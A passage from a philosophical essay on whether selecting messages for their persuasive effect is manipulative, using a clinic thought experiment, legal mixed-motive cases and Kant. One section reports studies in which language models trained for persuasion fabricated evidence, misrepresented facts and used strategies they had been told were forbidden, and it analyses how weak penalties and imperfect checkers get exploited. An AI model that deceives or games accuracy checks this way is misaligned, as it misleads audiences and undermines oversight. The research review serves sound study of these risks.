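At the limit, the judge convicts 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6 of defendants. If there were 100 defendants and the investigation incriminated one more innocent person, only 30 of the 61 incriminated would be guilty, and the judge would acquit them all.

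| Investigation | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Total convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Reveals the truth every time | 30 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Designed by the prosecutor | 30 | 30 | 60 | 70 |

By her own measure, the judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's investigation. She gets 70 verdicts right, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

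Yet the prosecutor's report is hard to fault on any of the four standards. It is literally true, and it leaves the judge with the belief the evidence supports. The prosecutor withholds nothing he has found, and the judge convicts because of the evidence. One can object only if a complete report must also cover what he could easily have found out. The same goes for a clinic that counts the cancers its test finds but never follows up its false alarms, since it could truthfully claim that its reminder leaves out nothing it knows.

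The judge would be better protected if she demanded stronger proof. If she convicted only when guilt was at least 90 per cent likely, the prosecutor could get at most about 33 of every 100 defendants convicted (0.3 divided by 0.9). But she can respond sensibly to the evidence only because she knows how he designed the investigation. If she thought the investigation was infallible, he could choose one that incriminated everybody. Patients who don't know what a clinic has chosen to measure are closer to the position of a judge who thinks the investigation is infallible.

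Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, draw on the same theory to train language models to persuade other models. Training made even small models much more persuasive. The theory concerns partial disclosure by a sender who can't lie, but the training reward depended only on how far the other model's stance moved in the desired direction. Since the reward didn't require honest reporting, as the prosecutor's duty does, we can't infer from the gains how much an honest sender could have achieved.

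### The argument that every message selects

Senders can answer demands for a stricter check much as the surgeon's defenders did, by pointing out that every message has to select and emphasise something. A text message, for example, is too short to include all the relevant medical information.

This reply doesn't excuse every omission. The clinic has to leave something out of its reminder, but it could cover false alarms in one short sentence.

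The reply is stronger when the sender can't avoid the choice, as with the order of the two rates. Even then, having to choose doesn't by itself justify choosing for effect, as with the shove on the subway. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point only about non-rational influence, so it arguably doesn't apply to a nurse who puts the most serious side effect first because patients remember best what they hear first. The effect she wants is for patients to remember what matters most to their decision.

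The surgeon could settle the order without regard to consent by tossing a coin, following a fixed hospital rule or asking which order the patient prefers. A defender of the surgeon could argue that she can't forget what she knows about the two orders, so even if she tosses a coin, she knows that some patients will hear the one that makes them more likely to refuse. But she would only be foreseeing that effect, not choosing the order to produce it.

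With a coin toss, though, some patients may hear the mortality rate first, refuse an operation that is clearly in their interest, and die. Preventing those deaths would be a good reason to put survival first. But it would be just as good a reason if the surgeon could have avoided the choice, so the fact that she couldn't adds little to her defence.

### How the standard limits selection for effect

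Suppose the clinic writes five reminders about the screening test, and the only thing a patient might be missing is information about false alarms. The booking figures are again invented.

| Reminder | Bookings per 100 patients | Standards met |
|---|---|---|
| "The test finds nine out of ten cancers" | 30 | Literal truth |
| The same line, plus a warning that most positive results are false alarms | 25 | Literal truth, true impression |
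| The same line and warning, plus the technical figures | 22 | Literal truth, true impression, completeness |
| Plain counts of cancers found, cancers missed and false alarms | 20 | All four |
| The same plain counts, with false alarms first | 17 | All four |

If the doctor checks only for literal truth, all five reminders pass. The clinic sends the one with 30 bookings, and choosing for effect can raise bookings by up to 13 per 100 patients. If she also requires a true impression, the maximum gain falls to 8. Adding completeness reduces it to 5, and also requiring the reminder to reveal reasons reduces it to 3. Other drafts would give different numbers, but adding standards can never increase the maximum gain, because each standard can only remove drafts from the pool.

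The clinic always sends the most effective draft that passes, whichever check the doctor uses. So a patient who receives the "nine out of ten" reminder and later learns about the false alarms could complain equally well that the clinic gave too much weight to bookings or that the check was too weak.

We could tell which complaint she has by asking whether she would mind receiving the plain counts in the order that brings in 20 bookings, knowing that the clinic chose that order for the three extra bookings. If she wouldn't mind, her complaint was that the check was too lax, and a stricter one would have answered it. If she would mind, she objects to the clinic choosing by effect even between two messages that both reveal her reasons. A stricter check would answer that objection only if it left the clinic with no choice of message.

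## How selection for effect exploits an imperfect accuracy check

So far, the clinic's doctor has never passed a draft by mistake. Suppose instead that she sometimes overlooks a false statement, so that one in every hundred drafts she passes is false. If the clinic picked one of these drafts at random, it would run a 1 per cent risk of telling patients something untrue. Although every draft has passed the same check, sending the most effective one carries the same risk only if false drafts are no better than true ones at bringing in bookings.

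### How the risk grows with the pool

In the worst case, a false draft always brings in more bookings than a true one. The clinic then sends a false message whenever the pool contains at least one false draft. If the doctor's mistakes are independent of one another, the chance that N drafts are all true is 0.99^N, so

P(the clinic sends a false message) = 1 − 0.99^N

The risk is 11.4 per cent with 12 drafts and 63.4 per cent with 100. The doctor checks as carefully as before, but ranking the drafts by bookings now picks out whatever she missed.

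False drafts might have a smaller advantage, or none. The table compares the worst case with three milder ones.

| Drafts in the pool | False drafts always win | Each false draft is twice as likely to win as each true one | Truth makes no difference | Each false draft is half as likely to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 12 | 11.4% | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
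| 100 | 63.4% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

In the milder cases, the size of the pool matters much less, because a bigger pool contains more true drafts as well as more false ones. If a false draft is only twice as likely to be chosen as a true one, the risk stays just under 2 per cent however many drafts the clinic tests.

The advantage may grow with the pool, though. Men are only somewhat taller than women on average, yet the tallest person in a crowd of a thousand is almost always a man. Similarly, if false drafts are a little more effective on average, the most effective of a thousand drafts could be much more likely to be false than the most effective of ten.

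The doctor's mistakes may not be independent either. If the staff copied the same wrong figure from a leaflet into all twelve drafts and the doctor missed it, the message will contain that error whichever draft the clinic sends.

A clinic that wants a large pool of drafts needs a much better check. To bring the worst-case risk for 100 drafts back to 1 per cent, it would have to ensure that only about one in 10,000 of the drafts that pass is false. Adding a second reader might take less work. Suppose a colleague catches nine in ten of the false drafts that the doctor misses. She can read the winning draft and move down the ranking if it fails, which gives the same result as reading every draft. With 12 drafts, the worst-case risk falls from 11.4 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. But she will catch that many only if she doesn't tend to miss the same errors as the doctor.

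This weakens one defence of the clinic, that the doctor makes sure the drafts are true and the trial merely chooses among them. If false drafts tend to win, the trial favours the ones she missed. This counts against the staff even if they don't want a false message. If they know that false drafts bring in more bookings and test a hundred drafts anyway, they accept a far larger risk of misinforming patients than the doctor's record suggests.

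### Whether false messages win

There are reasons to expect either result. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that true claims tend to have more and better evidence behind them, and that people respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones. But a sender who can invent evidence isn't limited to evidence that exists. An accuracy check may also make things worse in one respect, because the false statements that get past a doctor are probably the plausible ones, which patients would also find hard to spot.

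The best evidence about people comes from experiments on political persuasion. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with language models. The researchers measured how much the conversations changed people's agreement with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100.

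In some of Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, the model wrote several candidate replies at each turn, 12 in one experiment and 20 in another. A *reward model*, a second model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict changes of opinion, then picked the reply it scored as most persuasive. This method ranks replies by expected effect, much as the clinic does, but without an accuracy screen.

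The clearest results came from two open models, which the researchers had tuned for ordinary conversation. Ranking raised their persuasiveness by 2.32 points, from a baseline of 7.3, and lowered the share of their claims that were accurate by 2.22 percentage points. Another language model with web search rated the claims' accuracy, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers.

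A fall of about two points is far smaller than in the worst case. Roughly 30 per cent of the smaller open model's claims were inaccurate. If 30 per cent of its replies had been false and a false reply had always won, choosing among 12 candidates would have produced a false reply almost 99 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough, since Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims rather than whole replies. But their result looks much more like a small advantage for false replies than a decisive one.

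They also found no sign that the inaccuracy itself persuaded people. Telling the larger open model to use made-up information raised its share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 points but didn't make it more persuasive. That is a fairly weak test, because the share changed so little. But when they compared all their experimental conditions, controlling for the total number of claims, the conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive.

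The number of claims a model made seemed to be the important factor. Across eight styles of argument, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and ranking added about one claim per conversation in the two open models. In Sober's terms, there was selection *for* replies with many claims and, as a by-product, selection *of* inaccurate replies.

The clinic could have the same problem even if false statements don't increase bookings. Suppose each claim in a reminder independently has a 1 per cent chance of being false. A reminder with 5 claims then has a 4.9 per cent chance of containing a falsehood, while one with 25 claims has a 22.2 per cent chance. If patients book more often when reminders contain more claims, the trial will favour drafts that are more likely to contain a falsehood.

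The extra claims may also be less reliable than the rest. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, down from 78 per cent. A writer who has used up the well-known facts about screening might likewise start using doubtful ones.

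Ranking has a larger effect when the candidates differ more. It added only 0.63 points on average to commercial models' baseline of 9.8. The researchers suggest that these models wrote more consistent replies, so the reward model had less variation to select from. They also estimated the effect of a sender picking the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and other features, which differ far more than twelve replies to the same prompt. The persuasive effect would be 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, but 30 per cent of claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent.

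In the same study, however, training the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment raised their accuracy by 4.89 points and hardly changed their persuasiveness. The imitated conversations may have come mostly from more accurate models, in which case the gain in accuracy had little to do with selection for effect.

Costello and colleagues provide another hint that lies aren't essential. In one experiment, they told four commercial models to argue for a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about, and allowed them to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory instead. Of the other three, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest share of false claims, 40.7 per cent, but raised belief the most, by 23.2 points on a 100-point scale. Grok 4 raised belief by 20.9 points with 82.1 per cent false claims, and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1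 points with 88.6 per cent. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in many other ways.

### Learning from the winners

Just as the clinic's writers learn from earlier campaigns, developers can train a language model on whatever persuaded its audience.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tried this with two small models, Qwen and Llama. They told the models to stay truthful and had them write two versions of each sales pitch, campaign statement and social media post about a news story. GPT-4o mini played 20 readers who chose between the versions, and El and Zou then trained each model on the versions that most readers preferred. The table shows how often the messages contained falsehoods before and after training, and how far the trained model's win rate against the original exceeded 50 per cent.

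| Type of falsehood | Model | Before | After | Win rate above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 0.08 points |
| Misrepresentation in sales | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 6.26 points |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 2.41 points |
| Disinformation in elections | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 4.16 points |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 5.44 points |
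| Disinformation on social media | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 2.82 points |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases. The exception was Llama on social media, which became both more popular and more truthful. In the other five, the size of the rise had little to do with how much the model gained. In sales, Qwen's misrepresentation of products rose much more than Llama's, but Qwen won almost no extra customers while Llama won many. Training on winning messages may therefore make a model less accurate even when falsehoods don't help it win.

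These figures are less dramatic than those in the paper's abstract, which reports 188.6 per cent more disinformation on social media. That is Qwen's rise from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent under a second method, which also trained the model to predict the readers' comments. The abstract also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, although the two results come from different training methods.

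Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a much larger effect. They trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The prosecutor received a fixed list of evidence and had three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger model. They instructed the prosecutor to be honest, but apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the training rewarded only the rise in the juror's estimated probability of conviction.

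Any evidence that isn't on the fixed list counts as invented. With a juror who started at a 10 per cent chance of conviction, the prosecutors invented about one piece of evidence per case before training and more than six afterwards. They also became far more persuasive. The smaller model raised the juror's estimate by 49 percentage points before training and by 86, out of a possible 90, afterwards.

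Here, the juror's beliefs changed more when the models gave false information, misrepresented real evidence, or told the juror outright what to believe. They also changed more when the models argued logically, but the reward did not favor logical argument over the other tactics. Hackenburg and colleagues found no such benefit from false claims in political conversations. This may be because an invented witness can decide a trial, while one more false statistic rarely settles a political question. Simulated jurors may also be more gullible than people.

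Wei and colleagues then tried several ways to keep the prosecutors honest:

- **Clean demonstrations.** They first trained the models on examples that avoided 11 strategies they classed as misaligned, such as threats, false promises and fabrication. With examples from GPT-5.4 mini, the smaller model began with 45 per cent fewer misaligned strategies per case. Much of the benefit wore off once training for persuasion began. Some models listed the forbidden strategies correctly in their reasoning and then used them anyway.
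- **Better detection.** They trained the models to recognise fabricated evidence, which the models learned to do almost perfectly. This hardly changed how many misaligned strategies they used.
- **Penalties.** They subtracted points for each misaligned strategy. This cut the number of such strategies by 55 to 57 per cent, but the models gained less persuasiveness. The smaller model's effect on the juror rose by 27 per cent, compared with about 75 per cent when it trained on belief change alone. Penalties worked better in combination with demonstrations from GPT-5.4 mini.

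The clinic's doctor protects patients because she can both recognise a false draft and stop it. The prosecutors learned to recognise fabrications, but nothing in their reward discouraged them from using one, so it is not very surprising that better detection failed.

### Why a penalty is weaker than a veto

Wei and colleagues define their goal as a constraint. The prosecutor should be as persuasive as possible while staying above a required level of good conduct. But the reward they used in training trades one against the other. Leaving out the formatting bonus, it is

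reward = change in the juror's belief − 0.3 × (number of kinds of misaligned strategy used)

Suppose an honest argument raises the juror's estimate from 10 to 50 per cent, for a reward of 0.40. If adding an invented witness would raise the estimate to 85 per cent, the reward after the 0.30 penalty for fabrication is 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45, so training rewards the lie more than the honest argument. A constraint against fabrication would reject the lie however well it worked. Similarly, if a draft's accuracy score is added to its bookings, enough bookings can make up for low accuracy, but they can't if drafts below a pass mark are never sent.

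The formula also counts each kind of strategy only once, so a prosecutor who has already invented one witness can invent five more without increasing the penalty. This may be one reason the penalties reduced distortion, which includes fabrication, less than they reduced coercion.

A large enough penalty would work like a veto. With a juror who starts at 10 per cent, no strategy can gain more than 0.90, so a penalty of 1 would outweigh the gain from any misaligned strategy that the checker reliably caught. If the checker catches only one fabrication in four, the average penalty is only 0.25, and lying can again bring a net gain. A veto, too, stops only the fabrications that the checker catches. In this experiment, the same model served as juror and checker, so a prosecutor might have learned tricks that worked on it in both roles.

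Even with a perfect checker, the clinic's patient would still have a complaint. Wei and colleagues count framing, time pressure and pointing out what most people do among the strategies they class as *aligned*. A clinic that followed their list could still choose the line about how many patients have booked purely because it works.

### When selection for effect favours the truth

Some experiments support the opposite case, in which truth makes a message more persuasive. Costello and colleagues asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. Over 90 per cent of the theories were false. When GPT-4o was free to lie, it was about equally persuasive either way, raising belief by 11.9 points when it argued for a theory and lowering it by 12.9 when it argued against one.

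The researchers then repeated the experiment but told the model to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against the theory, but it raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued in favour. The effect in favour shrank partly because the model refused to promote the theory, or ended up arguing against it, in about 15 per cent of those conversations. But even when the model did as instructed, its effect was only 64 per cent of what it had been before.

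So an accuracy rule can make persuasiveness better evidence of truth. If two honest campaigns took opposite sides on one of these theories, the one that changed more minds would usually be right. The rule doesn't protect everybody, since accurate claims still drew some people towards false theories. The researchers attribute this to paltering (misleading people with true statements), which an instruction to be accurate doesn't prevent.

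This result gives the clinic little reassurance, because its drafts all argue the same side, trying to get patients to book. Even if honest arguments for screening beat honest arguments against it, the most effective argument for screening may not be the most accurate one.

Effect and truth can also go together in debate. In a typical experiment, two language models argue for opposite answers to a question about a text, and a judge who hasn't seen the text picks a winner. *Win rate* is how often a debater persuades the judge, whichever side it argues. *Judge accuracy* is how often the judge picks the right answer when two copies of the same debater face each other. Training a debater makes judges more accurate only if it helps the debater defend right answers more than wrong ones. If it helped both equally, the debater would win more often against other debaters, but judges would be no more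 accurate.

There is some evidence that selecting arguments for persuasiveness can favour accurate ones. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that optimising debaters for persuasiveness improves performance. In its own experiments, models were most persuasive when they defended positions that matched their beliefs, which the researchers take as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. However, the models sometimes produced more elaborate and better arguments for positions they didn't hold. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) claims that selecting debate strategies for persuasiveness helps models generalise.

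People seem to benefit from debates as well. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), participants judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two AI systems than after advice from one. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better, and the benefit held even for people with strong prior beliefs. The study compared debate with a single adviser, so it doesn't show that making the debaters more persuasive would help.

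Debates like these raise a puzzle for process-based accounts. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the debaters' instructions made winning the primary objective and forbade them to concede. Gorin's honest persuader stops when she finds that her argument is unsound, but these debaters had to carry on. On his account, each speech looks manipulative, yet the people who listened to both sides corrected their judgments. A defender of the account could accept this, since opposing lawyers may each try to manipulate the jury and the trial may still be a good way to reach the truth because each side exposes the other's tricks.

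Patients read a clinic's reminder without hearing from anyone who disputes it. The clinic could get some of the benefit of debate by asking a critic to write a short reply to each draft, showing test readers both, and counting bookings. "The test finds nine out of ten cancers" would probably be less persuasive once the critic had mentioned false alarms. The trial would still select for effect, but it would favour drafts that persuade readers who have also seen the criticism.

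### What the experiments can't show about a fixed pool

Each of these experiments leaves out at least one part of the clinic's procedure, in which a checker screens a fixed pool of drafts and the sender then ranks those that pass by their effect on real people.

The training studies differ most from the clinic's case, because training changes what a model writes, while ranking can only choose from existing drafts. If none of an untrained prosecutor's arguments contains more than three invented pieces of evidence, ranking might select one with three but could never produce one with six. The results of Wei and colleagues therefore apply more to senders who keep learning from their winning messages than to a clinic that runs one trial. Hackenburg and colleagues did use a reward model to rank a fixed pool of replies, but nobody had screened the replies for accuracy first. A good screen might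 remove most of the falsehoods that ranking would otherwise select, or it might leave only the most convincing ones.

Simulated audiences add another difficulty, since a model may be persuaded by messages that would not persuade people. In the study by Wei and colleagues, a prosecutor learned to tell the simulated juror "I urge you to update your belief", which seems unlikely to sway a real one. The researchers caution that simulated jurors may not respond as people do. Debate has also been found to correct people's judgments but not those of weaker AI models, which is another reason to doubt that models can stand in for people.

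Researchers have run some checks with people. In El and Zou's study, participants compared pairs of sales pitches and preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent. Its appeal therefore carried over to people, but this doesn't show whether any of them were misled. Cheng and You asked 45 people to review 149 conversations in which a simulated listener changed its opinion, and the reviewers generally found the changes reasonable. This doesn't show that people would have changed their own minds as much. The persuader in those conversations was also an off-the-shelf model, not one trained to exploit the listener.

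To test its own procedure more directly, a sender could take many pools of drafts that have passed its accuracy check and have a more careful checker reread the winner and a randomly chosen loser from each, without being told which is which. If the winners contain more errors, selecting for effect is exploiting gaps in the original check.

With 12 drafts per pool and a 1 per cent error rate, a sender could probably detect the worst case, in which false drafts always win, by rereading around a hundred winners and a hundred losers. If false drafts are only twice as likely to win, the sender would need to reread more than 2,000 of each. A company that sends thousands of different messages a year could do that, but a clinic that runs a few campaigns a year could not.

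## But-for tests: would the same message have been sent anyway?

A clinic accused of caring too much about bookings might reply that the bookings changed nothing, because it would have sent the same message anyway. This reply relies on a *but-for test*, in which we imagine one factor absent. For a mixed process, that means asking two questions:

- Would the clinic have sent this message if effect had not counted?
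- Would it have sent this message if accuracy had not counted?

The clinic sent D from a set of six drafts, using a pass mark of 80. If it had ignored effect, it would have sent A, the most accurate draft. If it had ignored accuracy, it would have sent F, the draft with the most bookings. It would not have sent D in either case, so both accuracy and effect made a difference.

That doesn't tell a patient whether the clinic gave effect too much weight. With a pass mark of 90, the clinic would have sent B, and with a pass mark of 65, it would have sent E. B is far more accurate than E, yet the answer to both questions would be no in either case. The US Supreme Court gave a similar example in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020). If one driver runs a red light and another fails to signal a turn, each mistake may be a but-for cause of their collision, but that doesn't tell us which driver was more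 at fault.

### When effect changes nothing

Suppose A had brought in 25 bookings per 100 patients instead of 10. It would beat D by one booking, and the clinic would send it. A clinic that cared only about accuracy would also send A, so selecting for effect would make no difference to what patients received.

This clears the clinic in one respect. A patient can't complain that the clinic's wish for bookings led it to send her a less accurate message, since A is the most accurate message it had.

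But the staff followed the same procedure as when they sent D. They used the same pass mark, ran the same trial and took the draft at the top of the same column. If A had brought in 23 bookings, they would have sent D again. On a process-based account, it would be strange for whether they had manipulated anyone to depend on a difference of two bookings that they neither controlled nor foresaw.

The puzzle arises because there are two ways to imagine removing the effect. If the clinic ignores the bookings column, it still sends A, so the bookings made no difference to which message patients received. If it keeps its procedure but A's figure goes back to 10 bookings, it sends D, which shows that the staff were responding to bookings. A patient can use the first test to find out whether she lost out, but the second seems more relevant to a process-based account.

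### Klenk's version of the test

Klenk also imagines a change in the message rather than in the sender's procedure. He describes a typical manipulator as someone who would have chosen his method "even if it did not reveal your reasons" for doing what he wants. The manipulator needn't consciously think this. It also doesn't matter whether the method was needed to get the result, so a clinic could manipulate a patient who was going to book anyway.

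To apply this to D, suppose most patients had booked only because the clinic was giving away umbrellas. The line saying that most patients had booked would still be true and might still bring in 24 bookings, but it would give nobody a reason to think the test worth having. If the doctor checks only for false sentences, D passes and the clinic sends it. On Klenk's account, the clinic then manipulates its patients, however carefully it checks each sentence. A doctor who also asks whether a draft helps patients see their reasons would reject D, so the clinic would send C instead and wouldn't manipulate anyone, even though it ranks the passing drafts by bookings.

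So Klenk's gloss is close to the question about accuracy, except that it concerns whether a message reveals reasons instead of whether it is accurate. It leaves out the question about effect. A sender may rank messages by effect as much as it likes, provided it would have dropped the winning message if that message hadn't revealed reasons. This test is lenient toward a clinic whose doctor approves any draft that bears even slightly on a patient's decision.

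The comparison works only if the altered message would be just as effective. A clinic might check nothing and send D only to get bookings. D gets them because patients see other people's choices as evidence that the test is worthwhile. If D stopped revealing that reason, fewer patients would book, and the clinic would drop it. The clinic would then seem to care about revealing reasons when it cares only about bookings. Klenk can avoid this result by asking whether the clinic would have sent a draft that revealed no reason but got just as many bookings.

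Klenk suggests a similar test for Headspace's notifications, asking whether the designers would have chosen them if the notifications had not revealed reasons for being mindful. He writes in his manuscript that the notifications are manipulative if the answer is "no". He probably meant "yes", since designers who want only engagement would have chosen the notifications even if they revealed no such reasons.

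### What counts as the same message

Suppose the clinic has two drafts, "Most patients your age have already booked" and "Already booked: most patients your age". A trial favours one, but without the trial the clinic would have sent the other. Effect made a difference if "the same message" means the same words, but not if it means the same content. If any reminder to book counts as the same message, neither effect nor accuracy made a difference in any of the examples so far, because the clinic would have sent a reminder anyway.

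If the but-for test treats messages with the same content as the same message, it would clear a surgeon who gives the survival rate instead of the mortality rate because more patients then consent. The two rates have the same content, but the patient's complaint is about the wording. Comparing content may seem sensible because few patients would care about the order of the words.

One solution is to describe the message in terms of the complaint. A patient who dislikes the line about other people can ask whether she would have received a reminder without that line. That question may have a clear answer, but to ask it she must already know which differences matter to her, and she can't learn that from a but-for test.

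### What the clinic would have sent instead

The claim that the clinic would have sent A if it had ignored effect assumes that it would have chosen the most accurate draft. A pass-or-fail check doesn't determine which draft it would have sent, because it treats A, B, C and D as equally acceptable. The clinic might have picked one of the four at random, giving D a one in four chance, or sent whichever draft the staff finished first.

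If the sender had ignored accuracy, the bookings column would still rank all six drafts, so there is a definite answer to whether the same message would have been sent. There may not be one if the sender had ignored effect instead.

Courts deal with such uncertainty partly by deciding who has to prove what. Suppose the clinic would otherwise have chosen at random among the drafts that passed. If it had to prove that it would more likely than not have sent the same message, it would succeed only if a single draft had passed. With two drafts, the chance of sending the same one is exactly half, which isn't enough, and with more drafts the chance is lower. If instead the patient had to prove that she would more likely than not have received a different message, she would succeed only if three or more drafts had passed.

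### How courts treat mixed motives

US courts often have to judge people who acted for both a lawful and an unlawful reason. *The Jurisprudence of Mixed Motives* (Verstein, 2018) found that courts could in theory choose among more than a thousand motive standards but commonly use only four, including the but-for standard.

In *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), a school board had declined to rehire a teacher who had told a radio station about a memo on staff dress and had made obscene gestures at students. The Constitution protected his call to the station but not his gestures. The Supreme Court held that the board should win if it could prove that it would have made the same decision without the call. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, a teacher with a poor record might be better off for having spoken out.

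The Court took a similar approach in *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989). Ann Hopkins had sought a partnership at an accounting firm. She had a reputation for being harsh with staff, but the head of her department also told her to "walk more femininely". The Court ruled that the firm could escape liability altogether by proving that it would have made the same decision without considering her sex.

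Congress changed this rule in 1991, as the Department of Justice's *Desert Palace, Inc. v. Costa* brief explains. An employee can now establish a violation by showing that race, colour, religion, sex or national origin was a "motivating factor". If the employer proves that it would have done the same anyway, it doesn't have to pay damages or give the employee her job back. A court can still declare that the employer broke the law, order limited changes and make the employer pay her legal costs.

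Caesars Palace in Las Vegas, for example, dismissed Catharina Costa, a warehouse worker, after a fight with a male colleague, whom it only suspended. The jury found that both her sex and a lawful reason had motivated the casino. It also found that the casino had not proved it would have made the same decisions if her sex had played no role, and awarded her more than $364,000. If the casino had proved this, the finding of discrimination would have stood, but she would not have received the money.

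This compromise suggests an answer for the clinic that sends A when A has 25 bookings. Effect influenced how the clinic chose, so the clinic can be criticized for that if selecting for effect is objectionable. But it owes its patients no remedy for the message, because they would have received the same one anyway.

*Making Too Much of Too Little?* points out that the 1991 rule seems to cover "even a smidgeon of bias", yet employees who sue under it have not had great success. Juries can also use the rule to compromise, by finding a violation but denying damages.

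Employees bringing other claims have a harder task. In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), the Supreme Court held that workers alleging age discrimination must themselves prove that age was a but-for cause, and it later held the same for workers who say they were punished for complaining about discrimination. In *Causation in Context*, Eisenstadt objects that the Court interpreted causation in these cases without considering what each law was for. Anyone who borrows a legal test to judge screening reminders also needs to consider what that test was for.

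*Bostock* extended the but-for test to employers who fire people for being gay. The Court imagined changing the employee's sex and nothing else. A man fired for being attracted to men would have kept his job if he had been a woman attracted to men, so his sex was a but-for cause. The Court reached this result even though the employers argued that sex wasn't involved, because they would have fired gay men and lesbians alike. As with A's bookings, changing a fact about the candidate can reveal that a decision depended on something the decision-maker might deny considering.

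*The But-For Theory of Anti-Discrimination Law* presents this as the test's great merit. It argues that courts have built up technical rules that obscure the simple factual question of whether someone would have fared differently but for a characteristic such as race or sex.

### When either reason would have been enough

Verstein imagines a boss, Doreen, who blocks an employee's promotion both because the employee is brusque and because she is a woman. Either reason would have been enough, so the decision is *overdetermined*. Under a but-for test, Doreen did not discriminate, because she would have blocked the promotion for the brusqueness alone. But the same test implies that the brusqueness made no difference either, which is absurd if these were Doreen's only two reasons.

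The clinic would face a similar case if A had 36 bookings, making it both the most accurate draft and the most effective. The clinic would send A whether it ignored effect or accuracy, so neither seems to have made a difference.

Changing one feature of draft A at a time shows that both mattered. If A had scored 70 for accuracy, the clinic would have rejected it and sent D. The clinic would also have sent D if A had brought in only 10 bookings. The same test doesn't work for Doreen, who would have blocked a brusque man or a polite woman, because either of her reasons is enough on its own. The clinic, however, sends A only if it both passes the check and beats the other drafts that pass.

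Doreen's escape is part of a wider problem. Verstein measures each motive on a scale where 1 is just enough to make someone act on that motive alone, and assumes for simplicity that motives add up. Call the lawful motive a and the unlawful one b. If someone acts on these two motives, the but-for standard makes her liable when

a < 1

The strength of the unlawful motive doesn't appear in this condition. Two invented employers show what follows.

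| Employer | Lawful motive (a) | Prejudice (b) | Total | But-for test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly prejudiced | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | Liable |
| Extremely prejudiced | 1.1 | 3.0 | 4.1 | Not liable |

In a companion article, *The Failure of Mixed Motives Jurisprudence*, Verstein (2018) grants that the but-for standard is intuitive but calls its wide acceptance the most important failure in this area of law.

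The same thing can happen with clinics. One clinic might always send the most accurate draft and use bookings only to break ties. When two drafts both score 96, it sends the one with more bookings, so effect makes a difference and the clinic fails the test. The clinic that sends A because A has 25 bookings passes, although it is less scrupulous and lets bookings override up to 16 points of accuracy.

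The best defence of but-for tests is that they suit questions about harm. In *Arlington Heights* (1977), developers alleged racial discrimination after a Chicago suburb refused to rezone land for low- and moderate-income housing. The Supreme Court found too little evidence of a racial motive. It added in a footnote that, even with such evidence, the suburb could have defended itself by proving that it would have refused anyway. In that case, the Court reasoned, the developers could not fairly blame their injury on the motive. A defender can add that most people have some unworthy thoughts when they make decisions, and that punishing thoughts that changed nothing would be unfair.

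This defence works better for deciding what a patient is owed than for deciding whether the clinic manipulated her. On Klenk's account, manipulation depends on what the manipulator does and aims at, not on how the target responds. So on a process-based account, the way the clinic chose its message can be objectionable even if the patient lost nothing.

Moral philosophers have discussed overdetermination too, but mostly to decide who deserves credit. Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges fair prices because honesty is good for business, and denies that his honesty has moral worth. Suppose the shopkeeper also wants to do his duty, and either motive alone would have been enough. In *What Kant Might Have Said* (1979), Richard Henson argued that the shopkeeper's honesty can have moral worth on one reading of Kant, since the motive of duty was present and would have been enough by itself.

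Barbara Herman replied in *On the Value of Acting from the Motive of Duty* (1981) that this leaves too much to luck. The shopkeeper's sense of duty might be enough to keep him honest when he has nothing to gain by cheating, but not when cheating would pay. On her view, his honesty has moral worth only if duty is the motive he actually acts on, because otherwise he does the right thing by accident.

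The clinic that sends A when A has 25 bookings resembles Herman's shopkeeper. Concern for accuracy would have been enough to choose A, but the same clinic preferred D when A had only 10 bookings. The clinic deserves little credit for sending its most accurate draft, because its two aims agreed by luck.

But an act can deserve no credit without being wrong. A shopkeeper who is honest for profit doesn't wrong his customers. Herman also allows that duty can limit what people do from other motives, as when someone pursues his own interests only in permissible ways. The doctor's check limits the pursuit of bookings in much the same way. Herman's argument is therefore a reason to withhold praise from the clinic, but it doesn't show that the clinic wronged the patient.

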